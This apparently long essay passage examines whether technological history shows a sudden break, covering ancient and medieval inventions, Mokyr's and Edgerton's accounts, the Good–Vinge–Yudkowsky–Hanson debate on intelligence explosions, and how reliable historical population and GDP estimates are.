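Part of the disagreement over antiquity comes from confusing invention with use. In the first century CE, Hero of Alexandria described a hollow metal ball that spins as steam escapes through two bent pipes. People have wondered why the Romans did not build steam engines. The ball spun fast but with very little force, and the joints that let the steam in either leaked or rubbed. J. G. Landels, a classicist who studied a working replica, estimated that it converted less than 1% of the fuel's energy into work.

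Wasting fuel would not by itself have ruled out Hero's steam device, since Thomas Newcomen's first engines were hardly more efficient. But Newcomen's engines made slow, powerful strokes that could drive a pump, and they stood at coal mines, where flooding was expensive and fuel cost almost nothing. Hero had no such customer, and no workshop of his day could have made a large cylinder with a tight piston. These differences are enough to explain why his device was not put to work, without Finley's explanation that the rich were not interested.

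Divers found the Antikythera mechanism in 1901 in the wreck of a ship that sank off a Greek island in the first century BCE. Turned by hand, it used at least thirty bronze gears to show the positions of the Sun and Moon and predict eclipses. It is too complex to have been a first attempt, so its maker must have belonged to a tradition of such work, and Cicero mentions similar devices. Yet nothing as complex survives from the next thousand years or more, until the astronomical clocks of fourteenth-century Europe.

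Bronze was valuable and people melted it down, so this example probably survives only because it sank. A list of ancient inventions compiled in 1900 would have missed it. But it would not change an estimate of ancient output, because a few rich owners used such instruments to follow the sky and nobody produced anything with them.

### Stirrups, ploughs and mills in the Middle Ages

The American historian Lynn White placed the great change in the early Middle Ages. His *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962) traces large parts of European society to a few simple devices. White thought feudalism grew from the use of stirrups, which held a rider in place while he charged with a lance. Frankish rulers therefore wanted armoured horsemen and granted land to support them. The heavy plough, with its iron blade and a board that turned the soil over, made it possible to farm the wet clays of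 northern Europe. It needed as many as eight oxen, more than one peasant owned, so villagers pooled their animals and worked the land together. The Domesday survey of 1086 lists more than 5,600 water-mills in England, about one for every fifty households.

Rodney Hilton and Peter Sawyer attacked the book in 1963 for drawing large conclusions from scanty evidence. The stirrup argument has fared worst. Few eighth-century Frankish warrior graves contain stirrups, and Bernard Bachrach argued in 1970 that Frankish armies won mostly through sieges and fighting on foot. Byzantine cavalry had used stirrups since about 600, but nothing like Frankish feudalism followed.

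Thomas Andersen, Peter Jensen and Christian Skovsgaard compared European regions with and without heavy clay soil, before and after the heavy plough spread around the year 1000. In their 2016 paper, they attribute more than 10% of the growth in population density and towns over the following centuries to the plough. That is a large share for one tool, but by their estimate nearly 90% of the growth had other causes. The plough was also not entirely new, since farmers in late Roman Britain already used some of its iron parts.

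White's account of the mills now seems much less dramatic, because the Romans had used them so widely. Other medieval innovations also seem less significant than they once did. In the 1970s the French horseman Jean Spruytte rebuilt ancient harnesses, and his horses pulled heavy loads in them without choking. Historians had believed that such harnesses half-strangled horses and that the medieval padded collar therefore multiplied their pulling power.

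White also suggested that Christian belief in human dominion over nature made Europeans more willing to use forces they did not fully understand. But China, which did not share that belief, had cast iron, the compass and gunpowder before Europe did.

### Were techniques lost everywhere?

Technology accumulates gradually only if people keep most of what they learn. In the third century, miners in the Roman Empire stopped using water power to extract metals on a large scale, and Wilson thinks the whole economy may have suffered. After Roman rule ended in Britain around 410, builders there gave up brick and mortared stone, and potters gave up the wheel for about three centuries.

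Most of these losses were local. Potters in Italy and the eastern Mediterranean kept using the wheel, and in the 530s builders in Constantinople put up Hagia Sophia, whose dome is over thirty metres across. Some areas even gained techniques while their neighbours lost them. The number of known mills rises slightly in the seventh century, mostly because of tidal mills in Ireland, which the Romans had never ruled.

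General losses tended to involve knowledge that few people shared. The recipe for Greek fire, which Byzantine ships sprayed at their enemies, was a state secret, and it was lost so completely that chemists still argue about the ingredients. Complex gearing was nearly lost too, although simple geared calendars survived in the Byzantine and Islamic worlds.

When we date technological change, we need to distinguish local losses from general ones. The history of Britain alone would show a collapse in the fifth century and a fresh start later. Across Eurasia as a whole, some regions fell back while the total stock of techniques kept growing, though more slowly in some centuries than others. Kremer's isolated Tasmanians had no neighbours to relearn lost techniques from, so their losses were permanent.

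### Macroinventions and microinventions

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, describes technological change as a mix of leaps and small steps. He calls the leaps macroinventions, which are radically new techniques with no clear precedent. Microinventions are the small improvements that make a technique cheaper, more reliable or useful for something else. Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was a macroinvention. John Smeaton later roughly halved the coal it used by testing and adjusting the size of its parts, without changing how it worked.

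Microinventions and macroinventions depend on each other. A new machine remains a curiosity, as Hero's ball did, unless microinventions improve it. These improvements get smaller and smaller until nothing is left worth changing, unless a new macroinvention appears.

In *Punctuated equilibria and technological progress*, Mokyr (1990) likened macroinventions to the bursts of change in a theory of evolution. The palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had argued in 1972 that species stay much the same for most of their existence and change mainly in short bursts, when a new species splits off. The analogy has limits, since mutations arise without a goal and inventors usually know what they want. Inventors can also combine ideas from unrelated trades, as Gutenberg is often said to have done with the wine press and the goldsmith's punch, whereas distant species cannot interbreed.

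According to the publisher's summary of *The Lever of Riches*, Mokyr found the classical world "largely barren of new technology", whereas medieval Europeans invented a great deal even though their society was less advanced in other ways. In Mokyr's account, technology improved only slowly and undramatically from the Reformation to the Industrial Revolution. *Beyond the Margin*, a review of the book in *Reason*, contrasts the ancients' toy steam engines with the horse collar, stirrup and mould-board plough of the ninth and tenth centuries.

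This ranking partly results from counting inventions instead of how widely they were used. The Roman Empire does much better by use, as the mills show. Europe also gets credit for some things it did not invent first. Mokyr (2005), in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, lists movable type, gunpowder and iron-casting among medieval European inventions, but China had all three centuries earlier. He agrees that medieval inventions added little to total output, because most people farmed and farming changed slowly.

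The third period, from 1500 to 1750, is the most interesting because its slow, unspectacular progress came just before the Industrial Revolution. If macroinventions alone drove growth, the Industrial Revolution should have followed the medieval burst of invention. Something else must have built up during the third period that a list of inventions does not capture.

### Why growth did not stop again

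Mokyr's answer is that people were learning why things work. The Nobel Prize's background essay, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), sets out his account, which distinguishes prescriptive knowledge, the instructions for doing something, from propositional knowledge, which describes the regularities in nature that make the instructions work. Before the eighteenth century, people had plenty of instructions but few explanations of why they worked. Mokyr described this in 2005 as a world of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy".

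People can use a technique without knowing why it works. Mokyr, in *Long Term Growth and Technological Change*, mentions Nicolas Appert, who found in 1795 that food keeps if it is cooked and sealed from the air. By 1814 the Royal Navy was eating canned meat. But nobody knew that bacteria spoil food, so people could only use trial and error to work out how much longer to heat a large can than a small one. The less people understand a technique, the more each improvement depends on luck, and the sooner improvements run out. Mokyr thinks this is why earlier bursts of invention faded. They gave Europe heavy ploughs, windmills and printing presses, but almost no lasting growth in income between 1300 and 1700.

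From the seventeenth century, the two kinds of knowledge began to feed each other. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) gives the example of air pressure. Evangelista Torricelli discovered it in 1643, Otto von Guericke built a vacuum pump, and by 1707 Denis Papin had a model steam engine. Inventions also helped science. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister published a design for microscope lenses that removed the blur and false colours, and better microscopes later let biologists see bacteria clearly. Mokyr regards AI as a new research tool of this kind, though he worries that institutions may adapt too slowly to the changes it brings.

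Mokyr thinks that besides knowledge, Britain needed craftsmen who could turn a drawing into a working machine, and it had an unusual number of them. A Swiss visitor wrote in 1727 that English workmen were "not inventive" but finished admirably what the French and Germans had invented. People who stood to lose from new machines also had to be unable to block them, and Parliament helped by giving rival interests a place to bargain. In his lecture, Mokyr says conditions for new ideas improved in Europe throughout 1450 to 1750, so the preparation took about three centuries.

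Mokyr (2008) had earlier admitted a difficulty in *Cultural Evolution, Innovation, and the Beginning of Modern Economic Growth*. Much of Europe had the right attitudes by 1650, yet industrialisation began a century later and only in Britain. He argues that many of the technical problems were hard and took a long time to solve. That is plausible, but an account that allows for a delay of a hundred years is difficult to test. The first cotton machines are a problem too, because James Hargreaves, a weaver, needed no science to build the spinning jenny in the 1760s. Mokyr's loop explains why growth continued through the nineteenth century better than why it started when it did.

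### Following the technologies people used

The British historian David Edgerton thinks most histories of technology are histories of novelty. In *From innovation to use* (1999), he argued that historians confuse innovation with use and so cannot answer many of the questions they pose. He proposes studying what people had and used, including old machines and the work of repairing them.

Edgerton's best example in *Creole technologies and global histories* is the horse, which he shows was in many ways a technology of the twentieth century. The British army had 25,000 horses before the First World War. By mid-1917 it had 591,000, along with 213,000 mules, 47,000 camels and 11,000 oxen. Only a third of the horses on the Western Front were for riding, so nostalgia for cavalry does not explain the increase. Trains brought shells and food to the end of the line, and horses hauled most of them from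 there to the guns.

The German army of the Second World War relied even more on horses than on the tanks it is famous for. It had 590,000 horses in 1939 and 1.2 million at the start of 1945. It assembled 625,000 for the invasion of the Soviet Union, far more than Napoleon had when he marched on Moscow.

New technology often increased the demand for horses. Railways brought more goods into cities, and horses carried them from the station to the shop. In 1924 Britain's largest railway company owned as many horses as locomotives, about 10,000 of each. The number of horses on American farms rose from 11 million in 1880 to more than 21 million in 1915, when the country already made far more motor vehicles than any other. A history that moves from the horse to the train to the car gets the order of invention right but leaves out most of this later use of horses.

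Counting how widely technologies were used can also mislead, because the most common technology isn't always the one that matters most. Germany used horses largely because it was short of trucks and fuel, and the American and British armies that defeated it in the west were almost fully motorised. An American Scientist reviewer of one of Edgerton's books agreed that historians should look beyond "firsts", but asked how far they should take his approach. Edgerton wants historians to study innovation and use separately, not to stop studying innovation.

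The date one chooses changes the apparent pace of history. The table dates two sources of power in three ways.

| | Water-mill | Steam power |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Third century BCE or earlier | First century CE (Hero) |
| First regular use | First century CE | 1712 (Newcomen) |
| Widespread use | Second and third centuries CE | About 1830 in Britain |

If we date the water-mill by its invention, the Greek kingdoms after Alexander look creative and the Roman Empire looks idle, but if we date it by widespread use, the empire looks more active. The possible dates for steam are so far apart that they support different theories. Steam power took more than seventeen centuries to arrive if we count from Hero. Newcomen's engine would put the start of the steam age before 1750, in a country that still ran on wind, water and muscle. But his engine wasn't a descendant of Hero's ball and worked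 on a different principle, so we could equally start counting in the seventeenth century.

John Kanefsky's estimates of power in British industry show how long the last stage took. In 1800, nearly ninety years after Newcomen's engine, steam supplied about 35,000 horsepower and water about 120,000. The two were roughly equal around 1830. By 1870 steam supplied more than two million horsepower, about thirteen times as much as in 1830. Dating the change by use therefore puts it later, but it is still sudden.

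### Slow causes and a sudden result

In his 2008 talk, Mokyr compared the Industrial Revolution to a phase transition, such as water freezing after steady cooling, to show that gradual causes can have an abrupt effect. He said that clusters of macroinventions had occurred in earlier eras, but that each eventually levelled off, while the Industrial Revolution's did not.

A little arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose each new technique leads on average to *R* further improvements, and each of those leads to *R* more. If *R* is below 1, the total that comes from one invention is

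$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

At *R* = 0.5, one invention produces a total of two techniques, counting itself. At 0.9 it produces ten, and at 0.99 a hundred. Once *R* reaches 1, the total has no limit. If printing, better instruments and scientific societies raised *R* by the same small amount in every generation, bursts of invention would have grown longer but still ended, until one kept going.

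The income figures also imply that growth sped up at some point. British income per person in 1890 was about $4,100 in 1990 prices, and it then grew by 1.4% a year. Mokyr points out that if it had grown at that rate for the previous three centuries, people in 1590 would have lived on $61 a year, which is far too little to survive on.

Gradualists can accept all this and still defend much of their view. Mokyr notes that in the 1990s many historians stressed how slow the economic change had been and wrote of the "so-called" Industrial Revolution. The economy as a whole also had no single threshold, because different trades passed it at different times. Cotton spinning changed within a generation, while building and farming changed much more slowly. Similarly, an apparently sudden burst of evolution in the fossil record may have taken tens of thousands of years, too slow for any animal alive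 at the time to notice.

The strongest argument for the gradual view concerns causes. Mokyr looked for a sudden event in eighteenth-century Britain that could have set off industrialization and found no revolution, conquest or major religious upheaval. That finding fits slow accumulation reaching a threshold better than it fits a special British cause.

But causes that build slowly can still produce a rapid change. By Mokyr's figures, growth in income per person rose from 0.15–0.20% a year, with frequent setbacks, to a steadier 1.5% or more. At the earlier rate, income took at least 350 years to double. At the later rate, it took less than 50. Every burst of invention before 1700 had faded, and someone alive then who knew this would have had good reason to expect the next one to fade too.

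## The view that tools changed while human minds did not

Mokyr explains the Industrial Revolution by what had changed beforehand, especially knowledge and skills. Some writers on AI think that what stayed the same matters more. The people who smelted Roman lead, built Newcomen's engines and designed the first computers all had much the same kind of brain. On this view, everything they made belongs to a single era, and any singularity is still to come. The argument runs roughly as follows:

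1. Human brains of essentially the same kind conceived every technical advance until very recently.
2. Those brains exchanged ideas through speech and, later, reading, at about the same rate per person.
3. The speed at which people think and exchange ideas is what limits progress.
4. So no past technology removed the limit.
5. A singularity in Vinge's sense would remove it, because it requires greater-than-human intelligence. So no past technology was a singularity.

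People often summarize this view by saying that "bandwidth and brainpower" stayed constant. No single writer seems to have come up with that pairing, and the steps in the argument come from several people with different purposes.

### Where the steps come from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good was writing about the future, but his argument also separates such a machine from every earlier tool. A steam engine could drive the lathe that cut parts for the next steam engine, but it could not design improvements such as James Watt's separate condenser.

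Vinge's 1993 essay extends the comparison to other animals, which often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can try out possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to run such trials much faster still would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals. This probably explains the order of comparisons in his 2005 talk. He lists the printing press, agriculture and fire, then the rise of humankind, which he calls "perhaps" the closest analogy, and finally the beginning of all life on Earth. The first three gave people more to work with but did not change the kind of mind they had.

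Vinge also described human minds as isolated and connected only by low-bandwidth links. He was arguing that traditional ideas of good and evil depend on such minds, not explaining the pace of technology.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, comes closer to the full argument. He writes that "essentially constant human brain architectures" carried out all technological progress in known history. He also lists speech among the reasons billions of people achieve less than their combined brains might suggest. Nobody can copy a thought directly into another person's head, so each listener has to rebuild it, and scientists spend years in school relearning what others already know.

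In his earlier piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argued that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence "closes the loop". For example, people with brain-computer interfaces could use their improved minds to design better interfaces. Science also builds on itself, but he thinks this has hardly changed the brain. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he said that the first person to invent Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, "did not become a Bayesian".

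### Is thinking what holds progress back?

The third step is the least secure. Yudkowsky's evidence for it is that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that people are scarcer than equipment. But astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators. If astronomers thought twice as fast, he says, they would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. At the other extreme, he says, only the speed of human thought limits progress in mathematics.

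The closed laboratories are weaker evidence than he needs, because the people who go home at night also prepare the samples and mend the instruments. A shortage of manual labour would therefore close a laboratory just as a shortage of ideas would. Invention is also only part of progress. Hero's steam ball lacked customers and a good workshop more than a clever inventor, and factory owners had electric motors for decades before they reorganised their factories around them. Reorganising a factory could also count as thinking, but if "thinking" covers nearly everything people do at work, the third step becomes very hard to test.

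Yudkowsky illustrates the limits of communication with a chess game. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people, about five thousand of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its strongest members could have played alone, so talking and voting combined their abilities to some extent. Kasparov still won, after four months and 62 moves. Yudkowsky partly blames the limited communication between the players, since someone who had analysed a position deeply could not transfer that state of mind to a hundred others. However, most of the voters were much weaker players than Kasparov, and Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game.

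Yudkowsky's doubts about large groups conflict with Kremer's model, in which twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. Yudkowsky thinks science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists, because discoveries have to come in order. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. If he is right, the fixed speed of human thought severely limits progress, because a larger population can't do much to make up for it. But then it is hard to explain why growth sped up for thousands of years as population rose. Perhaps extra people help a great deal when most problems have nobody working on them, but much less once each field has thousands of specialists.

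### Hanson's two objections

Hanson replied to Vinge in 1998 that the most important recent step in evolution was arguably the arrival of general language, which lets people express and reason about almost anything. A goldfish cannot understand people because it seems unable to handle abstract ideas at all. People can handle them, so they should be able to follow a more capable mind if it explained itself in enough detail. On this account, Vinge is right that the rise of humankind was a change in kind, but a superhuman machine would not be another change on the same scale.

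This argument is persuasive about understanding but less so about discovery. Someone can follow a proof in an afternoon and still never have been able to find it themselves. Vinge also distinguishes a faster mind from a better one. He doubts that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would produce any human insight. Hanson could reply that dogs, unlike people, lack language.

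His second objection concerned Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. For decades, computers and better communications had made engineers much more capable, yet the doublings did not come any faster. Hanson attributed this to design problems becoming harder as the engineers improved. If smarter machines also face harder problems, their progress may not explode.

Yudkowsky worked through a similar case in 2013. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5, and the total would never exceed 36 months. This is hyperbolic growth with *b* = 1. He does not trust the exact figures, but he thinks it would be a strange coincidence if chips became much harder to design just as machines took over the research. He also imagines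 minds that think a million times faster than people. In about 21 hours, they would experience as much time as passed between Socrates' birth and Turing's death. He thinks it would be odd if they still needed 18 months to produce the next chip, although he accepts that they might spend much of their time waiting for factories and experiments.

These two positions are compatible. Hanson's engineers got better tools, but their brains ran at the same speed as before, so their experience is weak evidence about what would happen if brains sped up too.

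### The 2008 exchange

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2008 on their shared blog. Yudkowsky distinguished the things people design from the process that designs them. People had improved everything from ploughs to mathematics, but they had not redesigned the brain. Occasionally an invention such as science improved the process itself, and then, he wrote, "everything proceeds faster from there".

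Hanson (2008) argued in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* that if this were true, human culture should have brought by far the largest rise in growth in human history, with smaller rises from writing and science and much smaller ones from anything else. By his figures, the arrival of humans, farming and industry raised growth by similar amounts. He found it implausible that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. (In southwest Asia, writing came about six thousand years after the first planting, which strengthens his point.) He also noted that scientific ways of thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect on their own.

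Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into what he had said. He said farming had not occurred to him as a major innovation. When he considered it, he thought it mattered because it led to perhaps a hundred times as many brains, even if poor food made each work slightly worse. Surplus crops later supported cities and specialists, and people in the cities invented writing.

Yudkowsky also denied that population or output measures the kind of progress he meant. His example was a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy. If the supply of prey is fixed, the number of wolves falls as the better hunters spread. Similarly, people can invent deadlier weapons without the population growing. Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to.

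Hanson had the stronger historical argument. History can't support a theory about what speeds up progress unless the theory predicts when progress should have sped up. But his own test is also shaky, because it depends on growth modes whose sizes change a lot with the assumptions.

### Does thinking happen only in the head?

The fourth step assumes that tools are not part of thinking, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers disputed in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for the other visitor, so it counts as part of his mind. Their test is whether people would call a process thinking if it happened inside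 the head.

They also described players of the computer game Tetris, who turn the falling blocks to see where they will fit. A quarter turn takes about 0.3 seconds with a button and about a second in the imagination, so using the button is a faster way to work out where a block fits.

If the tools people think with count as part of their minds, human minds have changed enormously since antiquity. John Napier published his tables of logarithms in 1614, and astronomers could then replace long multiplications with additions. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace reportedly said that logarithms had doubled the astronomer's life by shortening the work. Those astronomers had ordinary seventeenth-century brains, but the tables let them do far more reasoning per year.

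Vinge accepted much of this. He wrote in 1993 that every improvement in people's ability to find and share information is "in some sense" an increase over natural intelligence. He thought someone with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of the time. In 2005 he added that humanity as a whole was already a "greater-than-human source of wisdom". Taken literally, these remarks undermine the argument that all past technology left intelligence unchanged, because libraries and the telegraph also helped people find and share information. Vinge would presumably answer that the difference in degree is very large. In his 1993 essay, a person with a computer becomes superhuman only when the connection between the two is extremely close.

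Those who think minds stayed constant have a better reply. Nearly every mental aid before the computer stored information, moved it or carried out a fixed procedure, and a person had to choose the next step. Otto's notebook keeps what he writes in it and can't detect mistakes. Logarithm tables sped up each calculation, but the astronomer still had to decide what was worth calculating. Whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind is partly a question of definition, but it can't design a better notebook, and Good's loop depends on that ability.

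### What constant minds can explain

The argument also has a logical problem. If the same kind of brain produced both the slow growth of antiquity and the fast growth after 1800, the brain cannot explain the difference. Other things must have changed, such as the number of people, their tools, their knowledge or how they organised their work. Kremer, Mokyr and most others who have tried to explain the Industrial Revolution look to changes of this kind. Gregory Clark is a partial exception. Yudkowsky notes that Clark found signs that more conscientious British merchants and shopkeepers had more children, and argued that some genetic change probably helped. Yudkowsky considers this only a small caveat.

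Technology can advance suddenly even when human minds stay the same. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how one invention can lead to a different kind of invention, as when farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. People can then appear to leap ahead while making only a steady effort.

His other example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Fermi calculated that the reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. Below that point, each split caused fewer than one further split on average, so the radiation rose a little and levelled off. The 57th layer used the same kind of uranium as the first, but with it in place and the control rod far enough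 out, the average reached 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down.

Yudkowsky told this story as a warning about AI, but it fits the Industrial Revolution at least as well. A society can cross a threshold because it has more minds or better connections between them, even if no single mind has improved. So the argument gives no reason to doubt a break after 1800. It shows only that the break was not of Vinge's kind. That conclusion follows from the argument's first step and Vinge's definition, without the claims about bandwidth and what limits progress.

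Those claims are more useful for explaining how fast progress could go. Suppose tools do part of the work of discovery instantly, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If the tools do half, discovery goes twice as fast. If they do nine-tenths, it goes ten times as fast and cannot go faster until people hand over some of the last tenth. This could be one reason American output per person has grown so steadily since 1820, despite the telegraph, the telephone and the computer, though there are other explanations. It also helps explain why growth stopped accelerating after population growth slowed.

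A factor that is constant in one comparison can still explain a difference in another. Oxygen does not explain why one house burned down and the house next door did not, but it does explain why houses burn on Earth and could not burn on the Moon. Similarly, human brains cannot explain why 1900 differed from 1700, but they are a large part of the reason people built steam engines and chimpanzees did not.

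### Thinking outside the brain in 2026

By late 2026, human brains were no longer the only source of major new ideas. Carollo and colleagues cited the Navier–Stokes result in 2026 as a case of AI speeding up research. That result came in mathematics, the field Yudkowsky had used as his example of progress limited only by human thought. A second example, which concerns Good's loop, is AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The company's Gemini models propose computer programs, automatic tests score them, and the best become the starting point for further attempts. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method of its kind, from 1969, needed 49. It also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini itself, which cut the training time by about 1%.

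Both examples support the distinction between AI and earlier tools, because the models did work that people using notebooks and logarithm tables had always had to do themselves. They are little evidence of whether human thinking was the main limit on progress in Roman or Victorian times. AlphaEvolve also fits Hanson's point about language, since its results were programs that engineers could read and check. But it did not complete the loop Good described, in which a machine designs a better machine. People still chose the problems and wrote the tests, and a single 1% saving in training time falls far short of what Good described.

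## Can long-run economic data show a break?

Hanson's growth modes and Kremer's single curve are rival interpretations of much the same numbers. They differ most over the centuries between the first farms and 1500, when Hanson's theory implies a roughly steady growth rate and Kremer's implies that growth was already speeding up. Few states counted their people then, and none measured output, so the answer depends heavily on who estimated the numbers and how.

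### Where the numbers come from

In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry (2023) describes three ways to estimate past populations. Geneticists can work backwards from the mutations in living people, archaeologists can count what earlier people left behind, and historians can make educated guesses. Newberry thinks the first two are still too unreliable or patchy to give a world total over thousands of years, so nearly every published series consists of historians' guesses.

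Kremer's series is typical. He took a few estimates for dates before 10,000 BCE from a 1960 *Scientific American* article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, and used the *Atlas of World Population History* (McEvedy and Jones, 1978) for most later dates. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote popular historical atlases.

McEvedy and Jones began their estimate of early human population with the density of gorillas, about one per square kilometre. They assumed that early humans lived at a tenth of that density because they ate meat, and a given area supports far fewer meat-eaters than plant-eaters. They estimated that *Homo erectus* could have reached 68 million square kilometres of the Old World, supposed that a quarter of it was habitable, and got 1.7 million people. Humans later spread into colder regions, Australia and the Americas, which roughly doubled their territory and brought the total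 to about 4 million in 10,000 BCE. McEvedy and Jones mention only one check, that Aboriginal Australians lived at similar densities in modern times.

McEvedy and Jones covered the next nine thousand years in a single paragraph. They wrote that, "according to us," population grew by nearly 50% in the fifth millennium BCE and by about 100% in each of the next three, after which the doubling time fell to 500 years. They gave no evidence for these percentages, though they were open about their methods, writing that they hadn't just pulled figures out of the sky, or at least "not often." In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a "single speculative paragraph" in an older book, almost certainly theirs.

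In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the economic historian Timothy Guinnane examines the atlas country by country. He notes that for Burma it cites one count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet gives populations back to 400 BCE. The atlas also shows England growing by exactly 750,000 people in each half of the seventeenth century, and Austria by 250,000 every fifty years from 1650 to 1800.

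Other series agree with the atlas partly because their compilers copied from it. Maddison, whose income estimates underlie most work on long-run output, took many of his early population estimates from McEvedy and Jones. For the year 1000, he changed only 23% of their figures.

Combining different authors' estimates can also create an event that never happened. Some bloggers, Hanson among them, once asked what had made world population jump around 500 BCE. In *World population 500BC*, Collins (2011) examined how the U.S. Census Bureau had compiled the low estimates behind the apparent jump and doubted that there had been any major event. The Bureau's low estimate is 100 million for 500 BCE, 162 million for 400 BCE and 150 million for 200 BCE. Taken literally, these figures mean that the world's population grew by 62% in the first of those centuries, faster than in any other century before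 the nineteenth. But the first and last figures come from McEvedy and Jones, while the middle one comes from the French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben, the only author in the table with an estimate for that year.

### How assumptions return as findings

McEvedy and Jones put the world's population in 1 CE at 170 million, while most other estimates are near 300 million. They based their figure mainly on their study of the Roman Empire, but they also argued that it fits better on the "exponentially rising curve" they believed everyone accepted. They suspected that Deevey had read his figure, 133 million, off his graph in the same way. Kremer then used the 170 million figure as data to test what kind of curve population had followed.

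The HYDE database, another common source, has a similar problem. Its 2010 figures, as given in the table *Estimates of historical world population*, rise from 11 million in 6000 BCE to 18, 28, 45, 72 and then 115 million at thousand-year intervals, each about 1.6 times the one before. Real populations suffer plagues and famines and are unlikely to grow so regularly for five thousand years, so the compilers probably filled a gap by assuming a constant growth rate. Anyone who used these figures to test Hanson's farming mode would find almost perfect exponential growth.

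Estimates of world output require a further inference because they need an income per person, as well as a population, for each date. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (DeLong, 1998) uses Kremer's populations and infers earlier incomes from population growth. From the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. DeLong assumed that the same relationship had held throughout history.

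DeLong's early income estimates depend on population growth. Without his adjustment for new goods, income per person is about $340 when population hardly grows. Growth of 0.07% a year, which doubles a population in a thousand years, adds about $80, and the total matches his figure of $420 for 3000 BCE. From 10,000 BCE to 1800, his income per person only doubles, while population rises 225-fold. His world output before 1800 therefore mostly reflects the population guess, so a curve that fits both output and population has not been tested against two independent series.

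DeLong's rule treats a shrinking population as a sign of low income, so it also fails whenever something other than poverty kills people. After the Black Death, for example, England's population fell by half and real wages rose. Newberry still prefers DeLong's series, mainly because Maddison's begins only in 1 CE and does not add up to a reliable world total.

Guinnane's criticism also weakens some of the evidence for the Malthusian theory behind Kremer's curve. McEvedy and Jones often guessed a country's population from what its kind of economy could support. Ashraf and Galor used the atlas when they found that more productive countries had denser populations by 1500, so their finding may partly result from how those populations were guessed.

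### Garfinkel's critique

Garfinkel concluded in 2020 that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that almost nothing suggests the rise continued an old hyperbolic trend. A single increase in the growth rate fits the evidence at least as well. When he fitted a growth equation to population figures up to 1700, the plausible range for *b*, the strength of the feedback from size to growth, ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes both exponential growth and a value close to Roodman's, so we can't tell from these figures which view is right, even if they are accurate.

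Long-run data probably aren't accurate enough to show a break. Estimates of world population in 1 CE in the Census Bureau's table run from 170 to 400 million, and Biraben's 255 million is exactly one and a half times McEvedy and Jones's 170 million. The table below shows the effect of an error that large in either direction. It keeps McEvedy and Jones's figures of 4 million for 10,000 BCE and 425 million for 1500, and changes only the 1 CE figure.

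| Population in 1 CE | Annual growth, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Doubling time | Annual growth, 1–1500 CE | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.033% | 2,070 years | 0.088% | 790 years |
| 170 million | 0.037% | 1,850 years | 0.061% | 1,130 years |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 1,670 years | 0.034% | 2,040 years |

If the population in 1 CE was 170 million, growth was about 60% faster after that date than before it, as one would expect on an accelerating curve. If it was 255 million, growth was nearly a fifth slower after that date than before. An error in the population estimate changes the later period's growth rate much more, because that period is shorter and had less total growth.

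The apparent acceleration also depends on the starting date. McEvedy and Jones thought that farming had little effect on world population until about 5000 BCE, when they put it at 5 million. By their figures, it then grew 0.07% a year until 1 CE, slightly faster than in the following fifteen centuries. The apparent acceleration therefore comes from including the five thousand earlier years in which most people still foraged. Hanson would expect this, but the figures are too weak to give him much support.

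### Christiano's and Roodman's replies

Christiano accepted that estimates of the population in 1 CE could easily be off by a factor of two, which is enough to ruin any inference about growth before or after that date. But he thought that without this evidence, people should mostly return to whichever theory was more plausible beforehand. For him that was continuous but irregular acceleration, because the step theory, with its three exponentials, needs more adjustable parameters. He also argued that people take the step theory seriously mainly because historians talk about revolutions, and that such talk involves the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population figures.

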